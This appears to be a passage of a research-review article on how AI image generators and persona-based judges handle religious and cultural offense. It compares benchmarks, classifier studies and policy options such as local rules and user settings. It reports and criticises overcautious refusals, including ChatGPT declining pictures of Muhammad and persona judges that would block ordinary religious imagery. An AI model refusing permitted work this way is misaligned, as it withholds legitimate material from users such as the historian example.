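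On the culture-specific prompts, the persona for the relevant region scored an average of 7.74, compared with 6.92 for the judge without a persona. On the controls, the averages were 6.63 with the persona and 6.65 without. Personas for the other five regions averaged about 6.9 on the culture-specific prompts, much the same as the judge without a persona.

The benchmark includes 1,297 prompts about religion. Many are harmful for the same reason as others, so the researchers averaged the scores for each reason before calculating the gaps in this table.

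| Region | Religion prompts | Distinct reasons | Gap between regional persona and no persona | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 224 | 28 | 1.46 | 1.00 to 2.05 |
| Middle East | 216 | 27 | 1.25 | 0.86 to 1.77 |
| South Asia | 256 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
| South America | 184 | 23 | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.83 |
| Europe | 192 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.51 |
| North America | 225 | 29 | 0.03 | −0.33 to 0.36 |

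The gaps for Europe and North America were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model may already encode more information about religious offense in those regions, or the prompts for those regions may have been easier to recognize as harmful.

"Religious harm" here covers curses, charms and accusations of blasphemy as well as sacrilege. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. Jang and colleagues used news and legal sources to link pictures of Latin American folk saints, such as the skeletal Santa Muerte, to crime. They acknowledge that these saints have many law-abiding followers and that the labels may repeat a police view of a minority religion. A persona judge that agreed with these labels would score well on the benchmark while misjudging the people who pray to Santa Muerte.

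The personas represent regions, so an Egyptian Coptic Christian and a Saudi Sunni Muslim share one. The researchers put Pakistan in the Middle East because most Pakistanis are Muslim, but left Bangladesh and Indonesia in South Asia. Each persona is an expert on the region rather than a believer, so its score is closer to a prediction of what would offend others than to a report of its own reaction.

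### Did regional knowledge make the difference?

The persona judges may have scored higher only because they were told to look for hidden meanings. To test this, Jang and colleagues kept the East Asian persona but replaced its paragraph of regional knowledge with Europe's. The average score on East Asia's culture-specific prompts was 7.67 with the correct paragraph, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with Europe's. On the religion prompts, scores were 1.09 points higher with the correct paragraph than with Europe's.

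This is good evidence that the content of the paragraph matters. Europe's paragraph was largely about neo-Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial, so it probably led the judge to look for things that were not there. The researchers ran this test only for East Asia and with only one wrong region's paragraph, so it is unclear whether, say, India's paragraph would have misled the judge as much.

However, the correct paragraph raised scores by only 0.22 points compared with no paragraph. In the main test, the judge with the full East Asian persona scored 0.95 points higher than the judge without a persona. The scores from the two tests aren't exactly comparable, but the difference suggests that other parts of the persona also raised the scores.

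One likely reason for the gap is that the personas were told to consider subtle and coded meanings, while the judge without a persona was not. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the researchers gave this hint to every judge and told the personas not to inflate their scores. The gap was then −0.10, and it rose to 0.59 when they removed both instructions. They argue that the hint alerted the ordinary judge to meanings it was supposed to miss. That is plausible, but it also means that a single sentence of advice might give any judge part of the persona's advantage.

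The result held across four models from OpenAI and Google, which had gaps between 0.40 and 0.82 on East Asia's prompts. The persona also raised these models' scores on the controls by 0.13 to 0.25, so it made them slightly harsher overall.

### Which objections do the controls answer?

The researchers chose prompts that would look harmless to outsiders, so a judge without local knowledge was likely to underrate them. The controls cannot correct for this because the researchers did not choose them the same way, so the 0.82 gap does not measure how often a judge would miss offense in ordinary requests. The selection matters less for the narrower claim that regional knowledge changes a judge's scores, which the test with Europe's paragraph supports. The filters that ship with several image generators also rarely flagged the culture-specific items.

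Naming the harm probably helped every judge. The judge without a persona gave an average score of 6.92, which is surprisingly high for scenes that are supposed to look harmless. Jang and colleagues say that naming the harm makes their gap an underestimate, since a judge who wasn't told what it was would miss more. They may be right, but naming it could also have led the personas to find religious harm in almost anything.

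The controls cannot rule this out, because they are all harmful too, and neither set includes harmless scenes such as an ordinary wedding or a well-kept shrine. A judge that gave 8 out of 10 to every scene from its own region would look excellent on the culture-specific prompts, but as a filter it would block many images of normal religious life. This is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants to use persona judges to decide what a generator refuses.

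The controls do answer the objection that personas simply make the model harsher about all harm. But the answer varies with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Gap on culture-specific prompts | Gap on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| Violence | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Sexual | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Religious | See the regional gaps above | No controls |

The personas were harsher about nearly all sexual content, but for hate and violence they were harsher only about the culture-specific prompts. Religion had no controls, so it is hard to tell which pattern it follows. The gap of 0.03 in North America suggests that personas don't automatically give religious scenes higher scores, but the Middle Eastern persona could still be too strict about them. The benchmark's overall result holds without religion and politics, the two categories that had no controls, though the gap shrinks to 0.62.

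The prompts are all in English, and the benchmark leaves out Africa, Central Asia and Oceania. These gaps limit where the result applies, but they are no reason to doubt it for English prompts about the regions the benchmark covers. A persona judge might do worse on a request in Arabic or Hindi, and nobody has tested one for Ethiopian Orthodox Christians or Aboriginal Australians. The requirement for two documented sources would also exclude many secret-sacred designs, because their custodians do not want them documented.

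The volunteers only confirmed whether each prompt was harmful. They did not rate it from 0 to 10, so no one knows whether people in a region are more offended by a scene that the region's persona scores 8 than by one it scores 6.

### Comparing a model with DIVE's raters

Rastogi and colleagues compared a model with people. They asked a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of the pictures in DIVE from 0 to 4. They then told it to take the perspective of each of the 30 groups of raters, such as Black women from Gen Z.

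To measure agreement, they used Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of ratings order pairs of pictures. Ignoring ties, it is:

tau = (pairs ordered the same way − pairs ordered the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the model and the people put every pair in the same order, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The average was 0.024 without a persona and 0.23 with one. A tau of 0.23 means the model ordered about 62% of pairs as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding examples of people's ratings did not improve the average.

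The improvement may have little to do with personas. The prompts with a persona explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, but the prompt without one only asked for a score between 0 and 4. Some of the scores given without a persona may therefore have been wrong because the prompt didn't say which end of the scale was unsafe. This would also explain why tau rose by a similar amount, between 0.19 and 0.23, for every gender, age group and ethnicity.

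A better test would give every prompt the same explanation and check whether a Black woman persona matches Black women's ratings better than a White man persona does. Larger models might do better. But DIVE's raters often disagreed even within their own groups, so no model could closely match all of them.

### Personas that exaggerate a group's views

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving a model a persona brings its ratings closer to those of the group the persona names. They had 23 models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales, and compared the results with human ratings. The human offensiveness ratings came from 251 people who judged 1,500 Reddit comments.

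The researchers compared the whole spread of answers instead of the averages. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the same comment. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle one. Two women chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. The averages are identical, but turning the men's answers into the women's would mean moving each answer by one step on average. On a five-point scale the similarity score is:

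similarity = 1 − (average number of steps ÷ 4) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

Without a persona, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Personas did not correct this in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. When these models rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black raters by 0.074. The drop was 0.035 for Asian people and for women, and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models did not respond to personas any better than smaller ones.

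The next table shows why. It compares each group's real difference from the average offensiveness rating with the change its persona produced in instruction-tuned models, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from average | Change produced by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

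Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the model exaggerated the difference by about half when it answered as a Black person. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the model rated them as more offensive when it answered as a woman. In general, the more a persona raised the model's offensiveness ratings, the further those ratings moved from those of the people it was meant to represent.

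That finding makes the CuRSE-Bench results harder to interpret. Every culture-specific prompt in the benchmark is supposed to be harmful, so a higher score always looks like an improvement. Occhipinti and colleagues compared scores with real ratings and found that higher scores were often worse. Their study used English texts and did not group people by religion, but a model could easily exaggerate how much devout Muslims find offensive in the same way.

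### Where the stereotypes may come from

One possible cause is that much of a model's training text about a group was written by outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text names a group, the author may well not belong to it. A model asked to answer as a Hindu may therefore draw partly on what non-Hindus have written about Hindus.

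The researchers tested this with four models from 2023 and 3,200 people in the United States. Some people answered questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. On several questions, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the answers of actual group members. For example, when asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. Models also tend to give less varied answers than people do, because their training rewards the most likely text.

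The effect did not appear in judgments of whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. The study is therefore better evidence about opinions than about ratings. It did not include religious groups, and newer models may behave differently.

Two papers from 2025 found similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas described themselves in more stereotyped and less varied ways than personas from other ethnic groups. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* gave models the moral foundations questionnaire for 19 cultural settings and found that the models understated the differences between cultures' moral views. Larger models were not consistently better. Personas can therefore exaggerate some differences, such as the one between women and men in how easily they take offense, and miss others, such as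 how much more Egyptians care about purity than the Irish do.

### Predicting groups instead of individuals

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three sets of human ratings, including D3CODE. Telling a model about a rater's background barely helped it predict that person's answer. Its accuracy was about 59% with or without the information, compared with 50% for guessing.

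The background information was more useful for predicting averages. When the models also reasoned about how a rater's background might matter, the correlation between their predictions and the actual ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.30 for each group and from 0.43 to 0.54 for all groups together.

The researchers explain this by dividing each person's judgment into three parts:

judgment = general opinion + effect of background + individual difference

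Background can help predict only part of the variation in how people rate the same comment. In D3CODE, no single characteristic, such as region or gender, explained more than 6.2% of it. A small effect of background is easier to detect in an average of many people's ratings, because individual differences mostly cancel out. If these differences are independent and have a variance of σ², they add a variance of σ²/*n* to the average of *n* people. With about 33 raters per comment, as in D3CODE, that is about 3% of the variance for one person.

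This supports using models to estimate the views of a large group, but not those of a particular believer. Even for groups the gain was small, and the largest improvement was in predicting the overall average. Some of that improvement may have come from averaging many slightly different guesses, whether or not the model understood any of the groups. Predictions can also improve on average while getting worse for particular groups, as Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black raters and women.

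### Correcting a model with people's ratings

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that personas often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. It proposes treating a model's ratings as a rough estimate and correcting them with ratings from people.

Suppose a persona judge, answering as a Catholic, gives 1,000 pictures an average offensiveness score of 6. Researchers then ask Catholics to rate 100 of the pictures, chosen at random, and their average score is 1 point lower than the model's for the same pictures. Subtracting that point gives a corrected average of 5 for all 1,000 pictures. The researchers needed a tenth of the human ratings a full survey would require.

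Subtracting a model's average error can correct an average rating, but a generator has to decide about one picture at a time. The model's rating could be 3 points too high for a reverent painting of Mary and 1 point too low for a mocking one. Subtracting the average error of 1 point from both would leave the second rating 2 points too low. A developer could use persona judges to search for pictures that might offend Catholics, but would still need Catholics to look at them.

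The method also collects the most human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. People in those groups would have to look at more offensive pictures, so the researchers say developers should pay them fairly. In a small religious community, a few members might end up rating nearly everything.

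## Should a generator follow one standard, local standards or the user's own?

Even an accurate survey of what offends each religious community would not tell a developer whose objections should limit what other people can make. Suppose a historian preparing a lecture on medieval Persian manuscripts asks an image generator for a picture in the style of the 14th-century Tabriz painting, with Muhammad's face visible as the angel Gabriel brings him the first revelation. She wants to show students how a damaged page might have looked when it was new, so a photograph of a surviving painting would not be enough.

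A developer could respond to her in at least five ways. It could refuse only pictures that harm people, hold everyone to the strictest community's rules, follow the rules of the place where she lives, let her choose her own settings, or apply different rules to making a picture, publishing it and aiming it at someone.

### Refusing only what harms people

Under a single rule based on harm, the historian would get her picture, because a reverent painting attacks nobody. The developer would not have to decide which religion is right. OpenAI moved in this direction in March 2025. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behavior wrote that staff had asked whether their discomfort with "offensive" pictures came from personal opinion or from a real risk of harm.

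A harm rule would also answer Laura Loomer's complaint, quoted by Al Bawaba, that Grok tried to avoid offending Muslims even though she did not live in a Muslim country. Loomer has a point that a religion's rules do not normally bind people outside it. Part of her complaint is weak, since millions of Muslims live in the United States and American free-speech law limits the government, not private companies like xAI. But private refusals can also narrow public debate if most people write and draw with a few companies' products. Time's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* describes a hypothetical word processor that prevents people from criticizing or even analyzing a topic that its makers consider harmful.

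Human rights experts convened in Morocco by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) drew a similar line between insulting a religion and inciting hatred of its followers (OHCHR, *Rabat Plan of Action*, 2012). An international treaty requires states to ban advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. But the experts concluded that freedom of religion does not include a right to a religion "free from criticism or ridicule", and they urged states to repeal blasphemy laws. They had found that these laws discourage debate within and between religions, often protect some religions more than others, and lead to the persecution of minorities, dissenters and atheists.

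The experts proposed that courts consider six things before treating speech as criminal incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form, the size of the audience, and the likelihood of harm. According to the *One Pager Threshold Test* (2022), speech should meet all six parts to count as a crime. The historian's picture would fail at least three, since she does not intend to promote hatred, her audience is one class, and the picture is unlikely to lead anyone to attack Muslims.

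This test also helps assess the argument that pictures of Muhammad are dangerous because they provoke violence, a reason ChatGPT once gave for refusing. The experts were concerned about speech that leads its audience to act against the group it targets, which is a different danger from offended people attacking an artist. A developer may still want to protect its staff and users from such attacks, but treating the attacks as harm caused by the picture rewards whoever makes the most credible threats.

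A harm rule is hard to apply to religious images because many believers say that mocking pictures harm them. If Mahmood is right that such pictures wound believers' sense of themselves, a developer that blocks racist caricatures but allows insults to a prophet is counting some people's pain and ignoring others'. Expanding the definition of harm is also risky. Von Kessler writes in *Same Horse, Different Color* that a group of mostly Muslim states tried from the late 1990s to establish international protection against "defamation of religion." Von Kessler argues that the broader concept of hate speech later absorbed this idea, and that this endangers religious and political minorities.

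One can still distinguish an attack on believers from a breach of their rules. MPAC's *Support for Art Professor Fired from Hamline University* compares racialized pictures of Muhammad to blackface and antisemitic cartoons, but defends the use of the Tabriz painting in class. So a Muslim organization drew much the same line as a harm rule would. MPAC also thinks people should condemn the racialized pictures even where the law protects them. That is compatible with the Rabat Plan, which sets out what states should punish and leaves companies free to refuse more.

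### Following the strictest community

Grok's answer to Loomer came close to applying a strict community's rule to everyone. Under such a rule, the historian would get nothing.

The best reason for such a rule is that one side has more to lose than the other. The historian loses one illustration, which she could ask an artist to paint, while a devout Muslim may feel the picture as an insult to someone they love more than a parent. Generators also make the injury easier to repeat. The Danish cartoons of 2005 took a newspaper and a dozen cartoonists to produce, but today one person can make hundreds of worse ones in an afternoon. A company that declines to draw something does not fine or imprison anyone, so the usual arguments against blasphemy laws apply less strongly.

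However, nobody could apply this rule consistently to all religions. Some believers reject pictures of any living thing, so a generator that followed their rule could not draw a family at the beach. Religious rules also contradict one another. The church council of 692 ordered painters to show Christ as a man instead of a lamb, while someone who fears idolatry would prefer the lamb. A generator that followed both could not depict Christ.

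The strictest rule also overrides the views of some people within the tradition it is supposed to respect. An American company that refused to depict Muhammad would be siding against an Iranian Shia family that keeps his portrait at home. If it followed the Hindu reformers who reject images, it would also be siding against Hindus who want pictures of their gods for meditation.

A defender of the rule could limit it to a few prohibitions that many people hold strongly, such as the one on depicting Muhammad. This would be practical, but the developer would be choosing which communities to accommodate by their size, fame or the trouble they might cause. The developer would probably leave out the Bahá'í restriction on photographs of Bahá'u'lláh.

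Hamline University's experience is a warning about applying one strict view to everybody. Artnet News reported that López Prater's religious discrimination case against the university ended in a settlement.

### Rules that change at the border

Some companies already adapt their products to particular countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes reported plans for an Emirati version with content restrictions that match local laws and values. According to DW, X announced in January 2026 that it would block Grok's pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

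Companies have to obey local law or leave, and at least in a democracy, citizens can change the law, whereas they cannot vote out a company's policy team. Local rules also let a country restrict pictures without imposing its restrictions on everyone else. Under local rules, the historian would get her picture in Minnesota but almost certainly not in Pakistan, where a reverent portrait of Muhammad might count as an insult to him and few companies would want to take that risk.

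Location rules can be hard to enforce because users can disguise where they are. Companies may also fail to apply the rules they announce. X had said that only paying subscribers could still create or edit images with Grok, but the Associated Press found the next day that free users could use the editing tool (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

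A more serious problem is that local rules usually reflect the views of whoever holds power. A Shia family in a mostly Sunni country might want a devotional picture that the authorities consider blasphemous, and a Muslim feminist might want a cartoon about clerics. A location rule would silence these people, who may have few other ways to make such pictures safely. The experts in Rabat found that many states fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities.

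A company can reduce this problem by limiting what local versions may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, does not let localization override its more important principles, except to comply with the law. OpenAI also promises to tell ChatGPT users when it has omitted something for legal reasons and what kind of information it removed, which would be better than inventing a religious or technical excuse. But the legal exception covers blasphemy laws, so a dissenter in Pakistan would still be refused the picture, even if told why.

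Even so, an openly local rule would be better than hidden restrictions that spread abroad. Suzor warns in *An Export We Don't Want* that such restrictions on criticism of governments may already be spreading.

### Letting users choose

Neighbours and even relatives can disagree about sacred images. With personal settings, a Sunni user could turn off all pictures of Muhammad and a Shia neighbour could allow reverent ones. The historian could turn on historical religious art and get her picture. Personal settings protect dissenters better than local rules do, because dissenters don't have to persuade a government or a religious authority first.

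Personal settings offer the least protection against the most hurtful pictures. People who revere Muhammad rarely ask for pictures that mock him. Someone who wants to make a cruel cartoon will choose permissive settings, and the people it hurts will have no say.

One way to give other people a say is to let the person depicted decide. When OpenAI launched its new image generator in 2025, it let public figures opt out of being depicted. This works for living politicians, but Muhammad cannot opt out, and anyone who did so on his behalf would overrule the Muslims who disagree.

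Settings can also endanger the user. In a country with a blasphemy law, a record that someone had enabled pictures of Muhammad could be used as evidence against them. A developer could avoid storing the choice by having the generator ask once in each conversation. The generator could explain that many Muslims object to such pictures and offer calligraphy, a veiled figure or a visible face. Most people would probably accept the first option, so the developer would still influence the result by choosing which came first.

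The best defense of user settings is that they could apply only to what a person makes and sees in private, while another rule limits what that person does to others.

### Making, publishing and targeting

The fifth approach would let people make most pictures for themselves, add safeguards when they publish them, and refuse to help them use a picture against someone. The historian could make her illustration, show it to students who had agreed to see it, and put it behind a warning on a public website. If someone else asked for the same picture to send to a Muslim colleague who had begged them to stop, the generator would refuse.

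March argues that much depends on where and how people encounter a picture. Under the Rabat test, it also matters whether a work circulated in a restricted setting or was widely accessible.

A publishing safeguard can easily fail, as the warning in the Hamline class did. According to the Hamline Oracle's *Hamline video reveals painting of Prophet Muhammad was visible to students*, the class met online that day, and a painting of Muhammad was already on the screen when López Prater gave her warning. A cover that each student had to click to see the painting would have worked better. Rastogi and colleagues used a similar safeguard for DIVE, whose rating form showed only the prompt until a rater chose to view or skip the image.

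Rules about targeting could protect people from detention as well as hurt feelings. Bianet's *Social media personality Fatma Soydaş detained for insulting religion over 'AI-altered' images* (2026) reports that Turkish authorities detained Soydaş in July 2026 over images that her lawyers said AI had altered. A few days later, Turkey jailed her over "obscene" content, which she denied producing and said was AI-generated, according to Bianet's *Turkey jails influencer for posting 'obscene' content while projecting an Islamic image* (2026). If her lawyers are right about the first images, someone with an image editor can get another person detained for insulting religion.

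The main objection is that a generator's developer usually cannot tell what happens to a picture after the user saves it, and users can lie about their plans. This is true of a program that runs on the user's own computer, but less so of Grok, which posted its edits of women's photographs as public replies. The same company made the picture, published it and showed it to the woman targeted, so it could have applied all three rules.

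This approach offers nothing to believers who think that making the picture is wrong even if nobody else ever sees it, and I see no version of it that could. A developer can say at most that a private picture affects other people less than a public one, and that forbidding it would affect dissenters a great deal.

It seems right to treat making, publishing and targeting differently. A harm rule would cover pictures aimed at other people, and the user's own settings would cover private ones. The table shows how the five approaches would probably treat some other requests.

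| Request | Harm to people | Strictest community | User's location | User's settings | Making, publishing, targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna for a home shrine | Allow | Refuse, because some communities reject images of gods | Allow in most countries | Allow | Allow |
| Mocking cartoon of Muhammad, kept private | Probably allow | Refuse | Depends on blasphemy law | Allow if the user chose it | Allow |
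| The same cartoon, to harass a Muslim colleague | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on harassment and blasphemy law | Allow if the user chose it | Refuse |
| Remove the hijab from a stranger's photograph | Refuse if humiliation counts as harm | Refuse | Allow in many countries | Allow, unless the stranger's wishes count | Refuse |

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers have tried to define these choices precisely enough to build them into a model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three approaches to pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to reflect people's differing values instead of an average. The paper is mainly about language models, and pictures create some extra difficulties.

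An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A chatbot asked whether people may depict Muhammad could describe the views of several Muslim groups. A generator cannot do the same with pictures, because a set that included every reasonable version would include the portrait some Muslims forbid. It could instead describe the options in words and let the user choose, but someone would still have to decide which answers are reasonable.

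Personal settings would work much like a steerable model, which answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies. Sorensen and colleagues warn that someone must choose which perspectives to allow, and that broad ones can hide differences among the people they describe. A generator could avoid this second problem by offering a setting called "no pictures of prophets" instead of one called "Muslim."

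A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

P(model gives answer *y*) ≈ P(person in the population gives answer *y*)

This is useful for simulating a survey but would be absurd for refusals. If 70% of a population wanted a generator to refuse the historian and 30% did not, it would refuse her at random 70% of the time. She would get the picture after about three attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3), despite the majority's objection.

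A generator that matches a population's overall preferences can also be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reversed the two groups would still match the overall figure of 50%. If the groups were Sunni and Shia Muslims, a generator could match their combined preferences while misrepresenting both.

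Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published by October 2026 and found four that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism. All four treated the population as a whole, so none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a smaller group, which is what religious dissenters would need. Other researchers are reducing the resources needed to build pluralistic models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several views, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with others specialized in particular communities.

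### Classifiers that read the policy

To apply different rules in different places, a developer also needs a safety classifier that can follow more than one policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on labelled examples rather than the written policy, so it must be retrained for each new policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content as input and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. A developer could change "no pictures of Muhammad" to "no mocking pictures of Muhammad" and use the new rule immediately.

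The models OpenAI released classify text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but the company uses a related internal tool to check pictures while its generators are making them. This flexibility takes computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

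In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well image classifiers adapt to new policies, using a test they call SafeEditBench. They used an image editor to make a safe version of each unsafe picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Google's Gemini wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and people labelled the same 62 pairs of pictures under each one. The share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest.

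The strictest policy reads like the law of an imaginary theocracy. It forbids blasphemy, kissing, gambling and protests against a "High Theocrat", but it allows respectful pictures of prophets. The historian would get her illustration under this policy, while a company with much looser rules about sex and politics might refuse her, so policies don't fit neatly on a single scale from permissive to strict. The strict religious policy Gemini wrote does not match any particular community, and the study cannot show how well classifiers would follow one written by real believers.

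Piao and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows some of the results, scored out of 100. Scores for the most permissive policy are simple accuracy, because no pictures count as unsafe under it.

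| Model | Most permissive policy | Strictest policy | Overall, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 22.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.5 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| Piao and colleagues' best version | 54.2 | 66.2 | 49.4 |

The existing safety classifiers adapted poorly, although one of them, QwenGuard-7B, had scored 84.6 on the test designed for it. All did worse overall than a general model with no special safety training. A classifier that flagged every picture would score about 74 under the strictest policy (2 × 0.59 × 1 ÷ 1.59), higher than any model in the table.

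Piao and colleagues also propose a new training method, SafeGuard-VL, which first teaches a model to describe harmful details in about 100,000 pictures, then rewards it for judging pictures correctly under a given policy. The method raised the general model's score from 41.7 to 72.2 on UnsafeBench, an existing test based on OpenAI's content policy. This large gain mostly shows that the model became better at finding what one company considers unsafe.

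On SafeEditBench, their best version improved the overall score only from 48.7 to 49.4. It was trained differently from the version that did so well on UnsafeBench, and it did slightly worse than the original model under the strictest policy. With so few pictures, a gain of 0.7 could easily be chance. A developer could not yet rely on one of these classifiers to follow a carefully written policy on sacred images.

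### Who writes the policy?

Even with better classifiers, someone would still have to decide whose policy they should follow. OpenAI states that the developer "always decides what policy to use". The same classifier could apply rules written by Shia art historians, a conservative Sunni seminary or a government censor.

A developer could ask religious communities to write the rules, but it would have to decide whom to ask. CAIR's national office and its Minnesota chapter would probably have given different advice about the historian. Consulting only official leaders would leave out many women and members of smaller sects. The developer could instead ask several groups, including dissenters who may need to stay anonymous, to write separate drafts. It could then publish where they disagree and its reasons for choosing one rule over another.

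People also need a way to challenge the result. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes a study of 14 popular generative AI tools, few of which clearly explained how users could appeal a decision. If a generator with a published policy and a working appeal process refused the historian's request, she could find the rule it had applied and argue that the rule should not cover a reverent copy of a Muslim painting.
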